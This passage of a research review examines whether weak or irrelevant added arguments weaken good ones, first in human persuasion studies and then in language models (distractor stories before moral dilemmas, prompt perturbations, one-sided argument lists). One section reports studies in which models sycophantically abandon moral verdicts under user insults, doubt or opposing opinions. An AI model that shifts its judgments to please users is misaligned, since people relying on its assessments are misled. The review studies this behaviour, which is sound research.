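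The preprint *When Less is More: Bad Arguments Can Weaken Good Ones* tested dilution with arguments on topics such as law and AI regulation. People read either a strong argument alone or a strong argument with a weak one added. The first study found some sign of dilution, but the second failed to replicate it. In the third, a weak argument that opposed people's initial position made what they read less persuasive overall.

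The failed replication suggests that adding one weak argument has a small or unreliable effect. Obermaier and Koch added three or four weak arguments, which may be why their results were more consistent. The third study suggests that the reader's own opinion also matters. People tend to look harder for flaws in arguments against their beliefs, so they may be more likely to notice a weak argument when they disagree with its conclusion.

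### When more arguments persuade more

In a mock-jury study by Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974), people read arguments for the prosecution and the defence and rated how guilty the defendant was. Each side had one, four or seven arguments. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) reports that people thought the defendant guiltier when the prosecution had more arguments and less guilty when the defence had more.

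Seven pieces of evidence can make a better case than one, so even if more arguments persuade people better, that doesn't show that padding works. Pozharliev, De Angelis and Cascio Rizzo (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, distinguish two reasons the number of arguments might matter. Extra arguments can give people more information, or people can follow a simple rule that more is better. Only the rule would make worthless arguments persuasive.

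Petty and Cacioppo (1984) designed an experiment that could separate the two. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of making students pass an exam before they could graduate. Some believed the exam would start the following year, so it might affect them, and others believed it would start in ten years. The editorial gave either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak.

Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three, even if the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

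Another experiment in the same paper came closer to padding by mixing strong and weak arguments. Uninvolved students agreed more when given three strong and three weak arguments than when given only the three strong ones, but involved students did not.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explain such results with two routes to persuasion. People who are motivated and able to examine an argument judge it on its merits. People who lack either motivation or ability rely more on cues they can notice without following the argument, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments. A student with no stake in the exam can count the editorial's nine reasons without considering whether any of them is good.

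Relying on this cue can be reasonable. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) point out in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people may learn that length implies strength if the strong arguments they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed. The rule fails when someone adds length without adding substance.

Wood and colleagues tested this on 120 psychology students. They first counted how many facts and personal experiences each student could list about protecting the environment. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a graduate student argued against it. He gave three arguments, each about 75 words long in the short version and about 160 in the long version. The long versions had more words and detail but essentially the same information, so they are a good example of redundant padding.

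The long versions were more persuasive among students who had listed little. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers meant less support for environmental protection, these students averaged 4.92 after the long strong arguments and 3.59 after the short strong ones. They averaged 5.86 after the long weak arguments and 4.21 after the short weak ones. Length barely affected students who had listed a lot. They averaged 4.01 (long) and 3.95 (short) after the strong arguments, and 2.93 (long) and 2.76 (short) after the weak ones.

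The contrast between the two groups is less certain than these averages suggest. Each average came from 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not statistically significant. Students who knew more about the environment probably also cared more about it, so motivation might explain part of the difference.

Uninvolved readers don't always judge a message by how many arguments it contains. Chaiken (1980) gave people two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable speaker. Involved readers responded to the extra arguments, while uninvolved readers went by how much they liked the speaker. The speaker's likeability may have been easier to notice than four extra arguments.

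These researchers' definition of "weak" is another complication. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes Petty and Cacioppo, who define a weak message as one whose arguments produce mostly unfavourable thoughts when people think about them. Such an argument does more harm than the point about the friend's book. It is unsurprising that nine arguments chosen because they provoke objections persuade careful readers less than three do.

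The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition protects the theory from being disproved. If strong and weak arguments had the same effect on careful readers, researchers could conclude that they had chosen the arguments badly and keep the theory. His objection doesn't apply to the results for uninvolved students, because weak arguments made the message more persuasive to them.

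### What extra arguments suggest about the speaker

Extra arguments can also change what people think of the person making them. Bergman, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, found that someone who gives many arguments seems more expert, which makes people more willing to agree, but also more intent on persuading, which makes people less willing.

Rinaldo's newsletter *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* describes one of five experiments, in which 475 people read an email supporting a ballot measure. The sender seemed more knowledgeable but also keener to persuade when the email gave nine arguments instead of one. These two effects were about the same size, and the email with nine arguments was about as persuasive as the email with one.

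Catapano, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described three similar experiments. In the largest, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews were no more persuasive than one. With two reviews, the reviewer already seemed more expert and more biased, probably because 84% of participants expected one person to leave only one review. Someone arguing in an editorial or a meeting can presumably give more than one reason before anyone becomes suspicious.

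Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they thought of the speaker and checking whether their answers predicted agreement. This method can't rule out that people disliked the message first and then decided the speaker was biased. Experiments that changed what participants paid attention to provide better evidence. According to Rinaldo, Bergman and colleagues found that nine arguments were more persuasive than fewer when people were told to listen to experts, but less persuasive when they were told to be wary of anyone with an agenda.

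Rinaldo also describes work by Shu and Carlson (2014) on marketing claims. People's impressions of a product improved with up to three claims, but further claims made them sceptical. When the source had nothing to gain, more claims continued to help. Adding arguments is therefore most likely to backfire when the speaker has an interest in the outcome.

These experiments did not add bad arguments to good ones, so they show only that the number of arguments can cause suspicion. Weak arguments give people another reason to be suspicious. The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* argues that someone who offers a very unreasonable argument has shown poor judgment, which makes it more likely that their best argument has a hidden flaw. The unreasonable argument may also show that they are willing to persuade people with faulty reasoning. This matters most when the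 audience can't easily check the strong argument. Anyone can see why saving a life matters more than lunch, so a silly remark from Maya's defender should do little to weaken that point.

### Why the results conflict

The strength of the added arguments best accounts for the conflict. The health-check experiment gives the most direct evidence, because participants read the same strong argument and were randomly assigned weak or moderate ones alongside it. Adding moderate arguments raised agreement, while adding weak ones lowered it. The result is fairly firm for Obermaier and Koch's materials, but it doesn't establish a general threshold for how strong an added argument must be to help. In the "top 10" lists, mildly strong reasons lowered persuasion when a simple threshold would have predicted a gain.

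Involvement explains why bad arguments helped with some of Petty and Cacioppo's students and hurt with others, but it can't explain the rest of the conflict. Obermaier and Koch chose unfamiliar topics that mattered little to their participants, so extra arguments should have worked as a cue to agree, yet clearly weak ones still did harm. They suggest that involved readers might find weak arguments stronger, which is roughly the opposite of Petty and Cacioppo's view. Perhaps four or five one-sentence arguments are so easy to take in that even an uninterested reader notices the bad ones. An experiment could test this by placing the same arguments in a long article.

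There is good support for the idea that suspicion explains why many arguments can fail to persuade more than a few do. It is less certain that suspicion explains why weak arguments damage strong ones, and it explains the drug advertisements poorly. A drug company has no motive to exaggerate its own drug's side effects, so a listener has no reason to see the mention of dry mouth as a desperate attempt to make the drug look dangerous. Averaging explains the advertisements better. When a politician defends an expensive railway by promising fewer curves, both explanations are plausible. Obermaier and Koch's experiments can't distinguish between them because they measured neither trust in the politician nor people's thoughts as they read.

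## Irrelevant text added to moral questions put to language models

A limited search found no study that pads a moral argument and measures a language model's agreement. The closest experiments add text to a moral question. Some of that text is as irrelevant as the green door in Maya's case, but the question usually comes without an argument for any answer. These experiments can therefore show whether irrelevant text moves a model's moral judgments, and in which direction, but not whether it weakens a good argument next to it.

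### Short stories before a dilemma

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed their idea from psychology experiments on people, one of which suggested that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes shoppers more helpful. A distractor is an irrelevant text or image added to a question to see whether the answer changes. The researchers used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant short stories from a database of texts that readers had rated for pleasantness. In a neutral story, you come home from a party and brush the hairspray out of your hair. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

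The researchers removed stories with a moral lesson. They also removed emotionally extreme ones, such as those about a death in the family, because bereavement could excuse someone from their usual duties. They made these decisions by hand and acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. They then rewrote the stories in the second person and placed each one before every scenario, joining the two with the word "Later".

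Their main set of scenarios, MoralChoice, contains 687 clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Each scenario offers two actions. The researchers calculated the probability of each answer from the model's output instead of sampling answers, and averaged the results over both orders of the actions. They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have about three or four billion parameters each.

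Shaw and colleagues report the net change, which is the average of the signed shifts, and the magnitude, which is the average size of the shifts, ignoring direction. If one scenario's probability rises by 15 points and another's falls by 15, the net change is 0 and the magnitude is 15.

In ambiguous scenarios, the mean magnitude ranged from 10.2 to 20.9 points, depending on the model and the type of story. In clear scenarios, it was at most 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.1 for Gemma and Qwen, but between 21.8 and 30.7 for Llama. Llama also had the largest net change in clear scenarios, where unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of choosing the right action from 96.2% to 66.0%. The researchers reported this fall as 29.7 points, although the two averages differ by 30.2.

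The magnitudes are hard to interpret. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities a little, and because magnitudes have no sign, shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. The significance tests compare magnitude only with zero, which is easy to exceed. The study also had no equivalent of the no-information messages in the Siena experiment on thefts.

### Neutral stories compared with no story

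The most useful comparison for studying padding is between neutral stories and no story. The table gives average probabilities from the paper's appendix, for the right action in clear cases and for the action the dataset lists first in ambiguous ones.

| Model | Clear, no story | Clear, neutral story | Ambiguous, no story | Ambiguous, neutral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
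| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 54.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 68.3% | 69.5% |

Llama's average fell by 21 points after neutral stories and by 30 after unpleasant ones. Most of the 30-point drop, the paper's most striking result, therefore seems to come from adding a story of any kind, and the rest from the story's unpleasantness. The other three models' averages barely changed in clear cases.

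If a model averaged in a neutral story with a value of 50%, every probability would move towards 50%, and so would the mean. In ambiguous scenarios, the mean moved away from 50% in three of the four models. Shaw and colleagues did not test these particular differences for significance, so they may mean little, but they do not support averaging.

Llama's results fit averaging and disruption equally well. If neutral stories turned 46% of its answers into coin flips, its average in clear cases would fall from 96.2% to 75.1%. With the same share, its average in ambiguous cases would be 52.3%, close to the actual 52.0%. The match in ambiguous cases is a weak test because Llama's average there started near 50%.

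The researchers also ran the clear cases on eleven other models, for a total of fifteen. Neutral stories moved the mean towards 50% in twelve of the fifteen models, usually by very little. Five models fell by more than 5 points, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each fell by less than 0.3 points. A model that starts at 99% has little room to rise, so twelve out of fifteen is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. Averaging also predicts the largest falls from the most extreme starting points, unless the model gives the story almost no weight, but the larger models started highest and hardly fell.

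In two other sets of questions, the models judged someone else. For these, the story appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, as something that had happened to the model. The models rated 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank as "good", "acceptable" or "wrong". Neutral stories raised the probability of "acceptable" from 21% to 46% for Gemma, lowered it from 32% to 24% for GPT-4.1 and left it almost unchanged for the other two.

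The models also judged 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The middle-ground verdicts on this forum are to blame both sides or neither, and adding neutral stories changed their combined probability by less than one percentage point in every model. Neutral text changed some judgments without reliably moving them towards the middle.

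Unpleasant stories had a clearer effect on judgments of other people. They raised Gemma's average probability of "wrong" in the Norm Bank situations from 51% to nearly 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 55% to 87%. So irrelevant text can sway GPT-4.1, even though its answers shifted little in clear MoralChoice cases. The tone of the padding could matter more than its length, at least when a model is judging someone's behaviour.

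### Telling a model to ignore the story

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help. With this instruction, neutral stories lowered Llama's average in clear cases by 24 points, compared with 21 without it. Kemmelmeier's participants also gave diluted judgments even when told to separate useful from useless information. The comparison is loose, since Llama may have been bad at following a longer prompt.

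Letting a model reason before answering did not substantially help either, but the researchers tested this only on Qwen3-4B, with two random stories per scenario. In clear cases, the size of the effect after unpleasant stories was 5.3 points with reasoning and 5.0 without. After neutral stories it was 1.1 with reasoning and 1.9 without, so reasoning may have reduced an already small effect.

In one example, Qwen's written reasoning covered how an earlier bad experience with a dirty roommate might affect the user's decision. Tetlock and Boettger's students similarly found uses for irrelevant details. Qwen's inference has some basis, though, because the question in the MoralChoice prompt is "Which of the following would you do?", and someone who has just had an unpleasant encounter may be less likely to help a stranger. The story could therefore be evidence about what a person in that situation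 would do, even though it gives no reason to think that helping is wrong.

Shaw and colleagues began every prompt with a single irrelevant story. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a second irrelevant point would do further harm, or whether the same text would matter more at the end.

### How much answers change anyway

Language models change some of their answers even when an edit adds no information. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group of people or animals to spare another. They changed the labels, order, punctuation and instructions, but added no irrelevant facts or reasons.

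Separating the parts of the prompt with double bars or triple hash signs changed about 11% of the answers of Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in these tests. When one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose correctly at least 99.6% of the time with either separator. Meaningless edits therefore changed answers mostly when the choice was hard. Similarly, Shaw and colleagues found larger shifts in ambiguous scenarios for three of their four main models. The 11% probably includes some chance variation, because the model sampled its answers at random and the comparison had no repeat runs of the original prompt.

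Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did include repeat runs. They took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or to say that the post lacked information. Another model then inserted one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) into each post, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season".

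This is the closest test of an irrelevant point like the green door. Adding the extra sentence changed 8.1% of verdicts, removing an inessential sentence changed 7.9%, and altering a trivial detail changed 6.9%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard these rates as noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the original posts.

That comparison probably understates the effect of the edits. The 4% to 13% is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while the other rates compare a single run with the majority verdict from those three. If a model's verdicts on a post vary between two options, a fourth run on the original post should differ from the majority a third to two thirds as often as the first three runs disagree with each other. Chance alone would then change 1.3% to 2.6% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, compared with the 7.3% that changed under the three kinds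 of edit combined. For DeepSeek, the figures are 4.5% to 8.9% and 8.2%. The edits therefore seem to have changed some of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but DeepSeek's changes could all be chance.

The changes went about equally in both directions, with no systematic shift of blame from one person to another. This looks more like disruption than dilution. If the models had averaged in a neutral sentence, they should have moved from blaming one side towards blaming both or neither. But one short sentence is a small part of a post of at least 1,000 characters, whereas the stories in Shaw and colleagues' experiment were much longer than the MoralChoice scenarios that followed. The instructions asked for the sentence to be placed near the beginning if possible, so this experiment did not test placement either.

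Other changes of presentation had far larger effects. Rewriting a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% in a smaller sample. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a scenario about insider trading, where DeepSeek V3.1's verdict rates varied by 70.7 points across versions that differed only in morally unimportant ways. The model answered each version 300 times, so chance can't explain a gap that large, but it comes from only one scenario. A padding experiment would therefore have to keep the wording of the original argument exactly the same, because rewording a sentence could easily hide the effect of adding one.

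### When a narrator's self-defence backfires

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested additions that bear only slightly on the verdict. In one version the narrator insisted, for example, "I don't think I did anything wrong here". People are poor judges of their own conduct, so this is at best weak support for the narrator. But the addition raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

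In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one at first, but three blamed him after the edit. As with faint praise, a reader might take the bare assertion as a sign that the narrator has no better defence.

A simpler explanation, however, may be that the models responded to missing doubt or remorse instead of the added self-defence. The edit often replaced part of the post instead of only adding to it. In the post about tea, it replaced the narrator's question about whether he was at fault, and in another it removed "I felt bad for blowing up". To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to add the assertion and leave everything else in place.

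Weak evidence didn't always backfire. When narrators reported that other people thought they were wrong, verdicts moved 4.3 points towards blaming them. Both adding and Bayesian updating would predict this if other people's opinions count as some evidence. The models may also give more weight to what people report against their own interest.

### Remarks made after a model has answered

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Their moral questions were 240 short first-person accounts, such as one about pouring water on an open wound to clean it. A model judged whether each action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed the conversation, adding one remark from the user and a request for a final answer.

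Each test had a control conversation that was identical except that it left out the remark. A remark's effect is the share of verdicts that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. This subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway; the magnitudes in Shaw and colleagues' study are not corrected for them. The table shows the average effects across ten models.

| User's remark | Increase in changed verdicts |
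|---|---|
| Insults ("You are so stupid.") and bare doubt ("Are you sure?") | 1.8 to 2.9 points |
| Stronger disputes ("I don't think your answer is right.") | 7.5 to 8.8 points |
| Opposing opinions ("I'm certain this was wrong.") | 12 to 13 points |

Of these remarks, an insult is the closest to an irrelevant point, because it is no evidence of whether the action was wrong. It had one of the smallest effects. An opposing opinion is at least weak evidence, since the user could have noticed something the model missed. But insults and opposing opinions both put social pressure on the model, and neither accompanies an argument. The effect of an insult is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a green door.

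The averages also hide large differences between models. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points but had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the ten models in the table, changed its first verdict only twice in 24,000 replays.

Ambiguity also mattered in this study. Huang and Zhang had first asked each model about every action 21 times. Across the ten models, the fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on actions that had split a model's answers than on those that had always got the same answer. Most of the 240 accounts were clear to the models, so the overall average is a poor guide to hard cases.

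The shifts of 10 to 21 points in Shaw and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios are not directly comparable to the 2 or 3 points for an insult. The shifts are average sizes of change, regardless of direction, while the insult figure is a net increase in changed verdicts. After neutral stories, the net change for GPT-4.1 was only about 1 point in ambiguous scenarios and 0.3 points in clear ones.

Other differences between the studies could also explain the gap. Three of the four main models in the earlier study were very small. Its distractors were whole stories that came before any answer, whereas the insults were single sentences that came after one. A model tends to keep its earlier verdict when that verdict is in its context, which could reduce the effect of a later distraction. Nobody has run the same distractors on both sets of models, so model size is only one plausible explanation.

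### Longer reasons in a model's own answer

Another part of Huang and Zhang's study comes closer to padding an argument. They replaced a model's earlier answer with one supporting the verdict it usually rejected, then asked for a final answer without any remark from the user. The replacement gave the verdict alone, with a rationale of normal length, or with a rationale twice as long. The models had written the rationales themselves.

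The clearest results come from cases in which the model had sometimes given the less usual verdict on its own. If the models had ignored the planted text, they would have given the verdict in it 21% of the time. They gave it 58% of the time after a bare verdict, 69% after the normal rationale and 71% after the long one. Adding the normal rationale raised the rate by about 10 points, and doubling its length added less than 2.

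This is weak evidence against the idea that longer moral arguments persuade models less. But the longer rationales may have added good reasons rather than padding. The models also saw the text as their own earlier answer, so they may have kept its verdict to stay consistent. The same text from a user might have had a different effect.

The researchers also planted text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument, and was about as long as a real rationale. This time the text supported the model's usual verdict, and the user then disagreed. In four Claude models, the empty text protected the verdict almost as well as a real rationale, with a difference of 2.2 points. The claim of careful thought may explain part of this effect. When the researchers removed it for Claude Haiku 4.5, the real rationale protected the verdict better than the empty text did, by 14.2 points against an opposing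 opinion and by 6.5 points against a dispute.

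## One-sided lists of arguments on disputed questions

Huang and Zhang presented the longer rationales to models as the models' own earlier answers. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models lists of three to seven arguments from outside the model, all on the same side of a disputed question. This is closer to how someone would pad a case, although every argument on the original lists was relevant.

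### Thirty questions and two layouts

Ten of the 30 questions were historical, eleven political and nine religious. One asked whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good religious event. Its three arguments were that the split let distinct Christian traditions develop, preserved the original creed in the Orthodox churches and restrained the papacy's claims over the East. The 30 questions had 132 arguments in total, each a single plain sentence. Cisneros-Velarde checked by hand that the arguments were accurate, were on topic and supported the intended side.

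Cisneros-Velarde avoided topics with a strong ethical component, such as human cloning, because factual arguments about them are hard to find. The questions are therefore not quite moral ones, though deciding whether an event was good still requires a value judgment.

Each model first answered the question without any arguments, as a baseline. It then answered with the arguments in one of two layouts. In the block layout, the arguments formed a single paragraph before the question. In the dialogue layout, each argument was a separate user message asking the model to confirm it, and Cisneros-Velarde had already filled in the model's reply as "YES" or "I agree". The real question came after these exchanges.

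Some prompts asked for "YES" or "NO" and others for "I agree" or "I disagree". The prompts also differed in whether they asked the question directly or stated the conclusion and asked the model to confirm it. When a prompt stated the conclusion and asked for "YES" or "NO", almost every answer was neutral, with or without arguments. A fault in the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than a real refusal, since Llama 3.3 70B never gave a neutral verdict under any other wording.

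Cisneros-Velarde collected 50 answers to each prompt and recorded the majority verdict, counting refusals, balanced answers and ties as neutral. But the models ran at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, so the 1,500 answers per model in each condition amount to about 30 verdicts, and a different verdict on one question changes the result by 3.3 percentage points.

### How far the arguments moved the models

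Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answered "I agree" to one of the 30 direct questions (3.3%). The dialogue raised this by 40 percentage points and the block by 43.3. The table shows how many of the 30 questions each model answered with "I agree". The last two columns show a second experiment, in which Cisneros-Velarde replaced each question's arguments with those of another question, either from the same class (historical, political or religious) or from a different one.

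| Model | No arguments | Own arguments (dialogue / block) | Same-class replacements (dialogue / block) | Other-class replacements (dialogue / block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 17 / 12 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 13 / 14 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 5 / 17 | 5 / 17 | 2 / 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 12 / 3 | 12 / 3 | 5 / 0 |

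Relevant arguments raised every model's agreement with the side they supported, though most models still rejected that side on more than half of the questions. Newer models may be harder to persuade. GPT-6 Astra almost never changed its verdict in Huang and Zhang's replays, but those replays contained brief remarks rather than arguments.

Cisneros-Velarde suggests that the dialogue suits agree/disagree questions, because both are personal, and that the block suits impersonal yes/no questions. The evidence is weak. Across the five models, direct agree/disagree questions produced 56 agreements with the dialogue and 51 with the block. Direct yes/no questions produced 43 with the dialogue and 59 with the block, but gpt-oss-120b accounts for 13 of that 16-question gap. The paper's example of a yes/no block also states the conclusion just before asking about it, while the agree/disagree example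 doesn't. If the real prompts had the same extra sentence, it may have raised the block's yes/no count.

The planted replies in the dialogue are a bigger problem, because they can change the next answer on their own. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted a single "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on a different question about the same subject. The planted answer sometimes made the same answer more likely and sometimes less likely. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to answer "yes" after a planted "Yes" than after a planted "No" in only 19% of question pairs. For one Qwen model, the figure was 12% when the prompt cast it as a survey respondent and 81% when the prompt cast it as an assistant.

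The effect of a row of planted agreements therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and they don't always make another agreement more likely. In the dialogue, this effect is mixed up with the effect of the arguments, so the block is the better layout for studying padding.

### Longer lists did not reliably work better

Cisneros-Velarde found no clear trend linking the number of arguments to success. The next table totals the paper's counts for direct questions. Here a model counts as convinced if it was neutral or opposed at the baseline and agreed after reading the arguments. Each question appears ten times under each wording, once for each combination of model and layout.

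| Arguments on the list | Number of questions | Convinced, agree/disagree | Convinced, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 26 of 100 (26%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 4 | 7 | 34 of 70 (49%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |
| 5 | 7 | 20 of 70 (29%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| 6 | 3 | 8 of 30 (27%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| 7 | 3 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

Lists of four arguments did best under both wordings, but this doesn't show that a fourth argument helps and a fifth starts to dilute the case. Each question had only one list, so the lists of four were also about different topics from the lists of three or five. Models may have changed their minds more readily on those seven topics. Political questions produced the most changes of mind overall and religious ones the fewest, so topic clearly mattered. The figures for six and seven arguments come from just three questions each, so one question on which models rarely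 changed their minds could alter them a lot.

To separate the effect of the number of arguments from that of the topic, a researcher has to vary the arguments while keeping the question the same. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines the number of arguments in court cases. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave models different sets of arguments on the same public controversy: none, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. They used 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and collected 90 answers per model for each set.

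The results suggest that models' stances don't depend only on the number of arguments on each side. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When it read three arguments against the law and one in favour, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. This is one of the most extreme cases, and stances generally moved towards the side with more arguments. However, eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument shifted the answers by more than 50 points.

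One-sided arguments occasionally seemed to backfire. Llama 3.1 8B favoured banning TikTok 12.2 percentage points more often when given arguments against a ban. This difference could easily be chance, because Triedman and Shmatikov picked this example from many issues and, with 90 answers in each condition, the standard error can be as high as 7.5 points.

These arguments were relevant and mostly made new points, so even a clear effect of their number would be weak evidence about padding. Cisneros-Velarde also did not measure how strong each argument was. A single argument can have a large effect. Kaur (2025) found this in *Echoes of Agreement*, using 62 political propositions and a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Adding one supporting argument to the prompt raised Mistral's average from −0.28 to 0.79 and Llama 3.2's from −0.31 to 0.57, although DeepSeek-R1's fell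 slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. In a list of seven, one argument might produce the whole effect while the other six add nothing or even weaken it.

### Arguments borrowed from another question

The replacement experiment gives better evidence about irrelevant points. When each question came with its own arguments, gpt-oss-120b and the two Llama models together agreed on 39 of 90 direct questions in the dialogue and 31 in the block, up from 3 at the baseline. They agreed on 6 and 4 when the arguments came from another question in the same class, and on 3 and 2 when the arguments came from a different class. For these models, replacing the arguments removed nearly all of the gain.

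Mistral and Gemma seem to be exceptions, since same-class replacements produced exactly as much agreement as the original arguments. But according to the paper's text, any replacement lowered agreement. The figures for "I disagree" and neutral answers also match the originals in both layouts and both models, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. When the prompt stated the conclusion and asked "Do you agree?", same-class replacements cut Mistral's agreements from 14 to 0 in the dialogue and from 19 to 1 in the block.

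With direct yes/no questions, irrelevant arguments sometimes pushed agreement below the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B answered "YES" to five questions when given no arguments, and to none after a block of arguments from a different class. Gemma's count fell from seven to two. Averaging should have raised such low agreement, if it changed it at all, so it doesn't seem to explain these drops.

The word "Then" at the start of the final question may be responsible. It makes the question sound like a conclusion drawn from the list, and a model could answer "NO" because the conclusion doesn't follow. If so, the green door in Maya's case would do more damage as a stated reason for breaking the promise than as a background detail. Cisneros-Velarde did not test other wordings, so this is only a guess.

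Cisneros-Velarde takes the replacement results as evidence that the content of the arguments persuades the models, rather than sycophancy. The results don't fully separate the two explanations, because replacing the arguments removes both the reasons and the clue to the user's opinion. A user who lists three benefits of the Great Schism is plainly hoping for a favourable answer, and that hint disappears when the benefits are replaced with facts about NATO. A test could separate the explanations by having the user say only that the schism was a good event, which would keep the clue and drop the reasons.

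Someone who adds irrelevant points to a good argument still gives a clue to which side they favor, so a sycophantic model might keep agreeing with them however bad the added points are.

### Adding the irrelevant arguments to the relevant ones

Cisneros-Velarde replaced the relevant arguments with the irrelevant ones and never combined them. The experiment shows that irrelevant points alone do little to persuade these models, but it doesn't show whether they weaken a good argument. A judge who ignores irrelevant points and a judge who averages them in could both be unmoved by a list of only irrelevant points, but only the second should find a good argument less persuasive when such points are added to it.

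A researcher could test this with a small change, keeping each question's own arguments and adding some from another question. For example, a model would read the three points about the Great Schism either alone or with one, two or three sentences about NATO. The additions could come before the good arguments in half of the prompts and after them in the other half. Testing repeated points and weak points would require separate versions of the prompts.

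Tests of padding should compare the padded list with the good arguments alone. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, and that its refusals disappeared when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. If the padded list were compared with a prompt containing no arguments, padding could seem to raise agreement just by ending these refusals.

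Majority verdicts could also miss small effects. If padding lowered the probability of "yes" from 80% to 74%, a model at a temperature of zero would still answer "yes" every time. Armstrong instead uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". On this scale, the drop is 0.34 (from 1.39 to 1.05). If the drop varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 30 questions would have a standard error of 0.18, so an effect of this size would have borderline statistical significance. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the standard error to 0.13.

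*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) used a similar design in medicine, adding neutral or redundant evidence to patients' cases and measuring the change in predicted risk. The neutral evidence had no effect, and the redundant evidence left 97% of the estimates unchanged. But a patient's record isn't an attempt to persuade, so a model has less reason to treat a useless detail in it as a sign of a weak case.

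## The number of arguments before language models acting as appeal judges

Cisneros-Velarde's longer and shorter lists were about different questions. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, had language models write many submissions on the same court cases and had other models judge them. Their results show whether the side with more arguments tended to win.

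### Fifteen cases that had divided human judges

The 15 appeal cases came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, five from each. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which Suttle and Lillis take as a sign that competent experts can disagree about the answer, so a model can disagree with the court without being wrong. Competent people also disagree about many ethical questions, though probably not about Maya's case, since few people would leave the man in the street. The comparison is limited because both sides in a court case accept statutes and precedents as binding, and people arguing about ethics usually have no equivalent.

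GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten submissions of up to 300 words for each side of each case, which made 1,200 submissions across the four models. For half of the submissions, the advocate was given a summary of the arguments from the real case, and for the other half, only the facts and the legal question.

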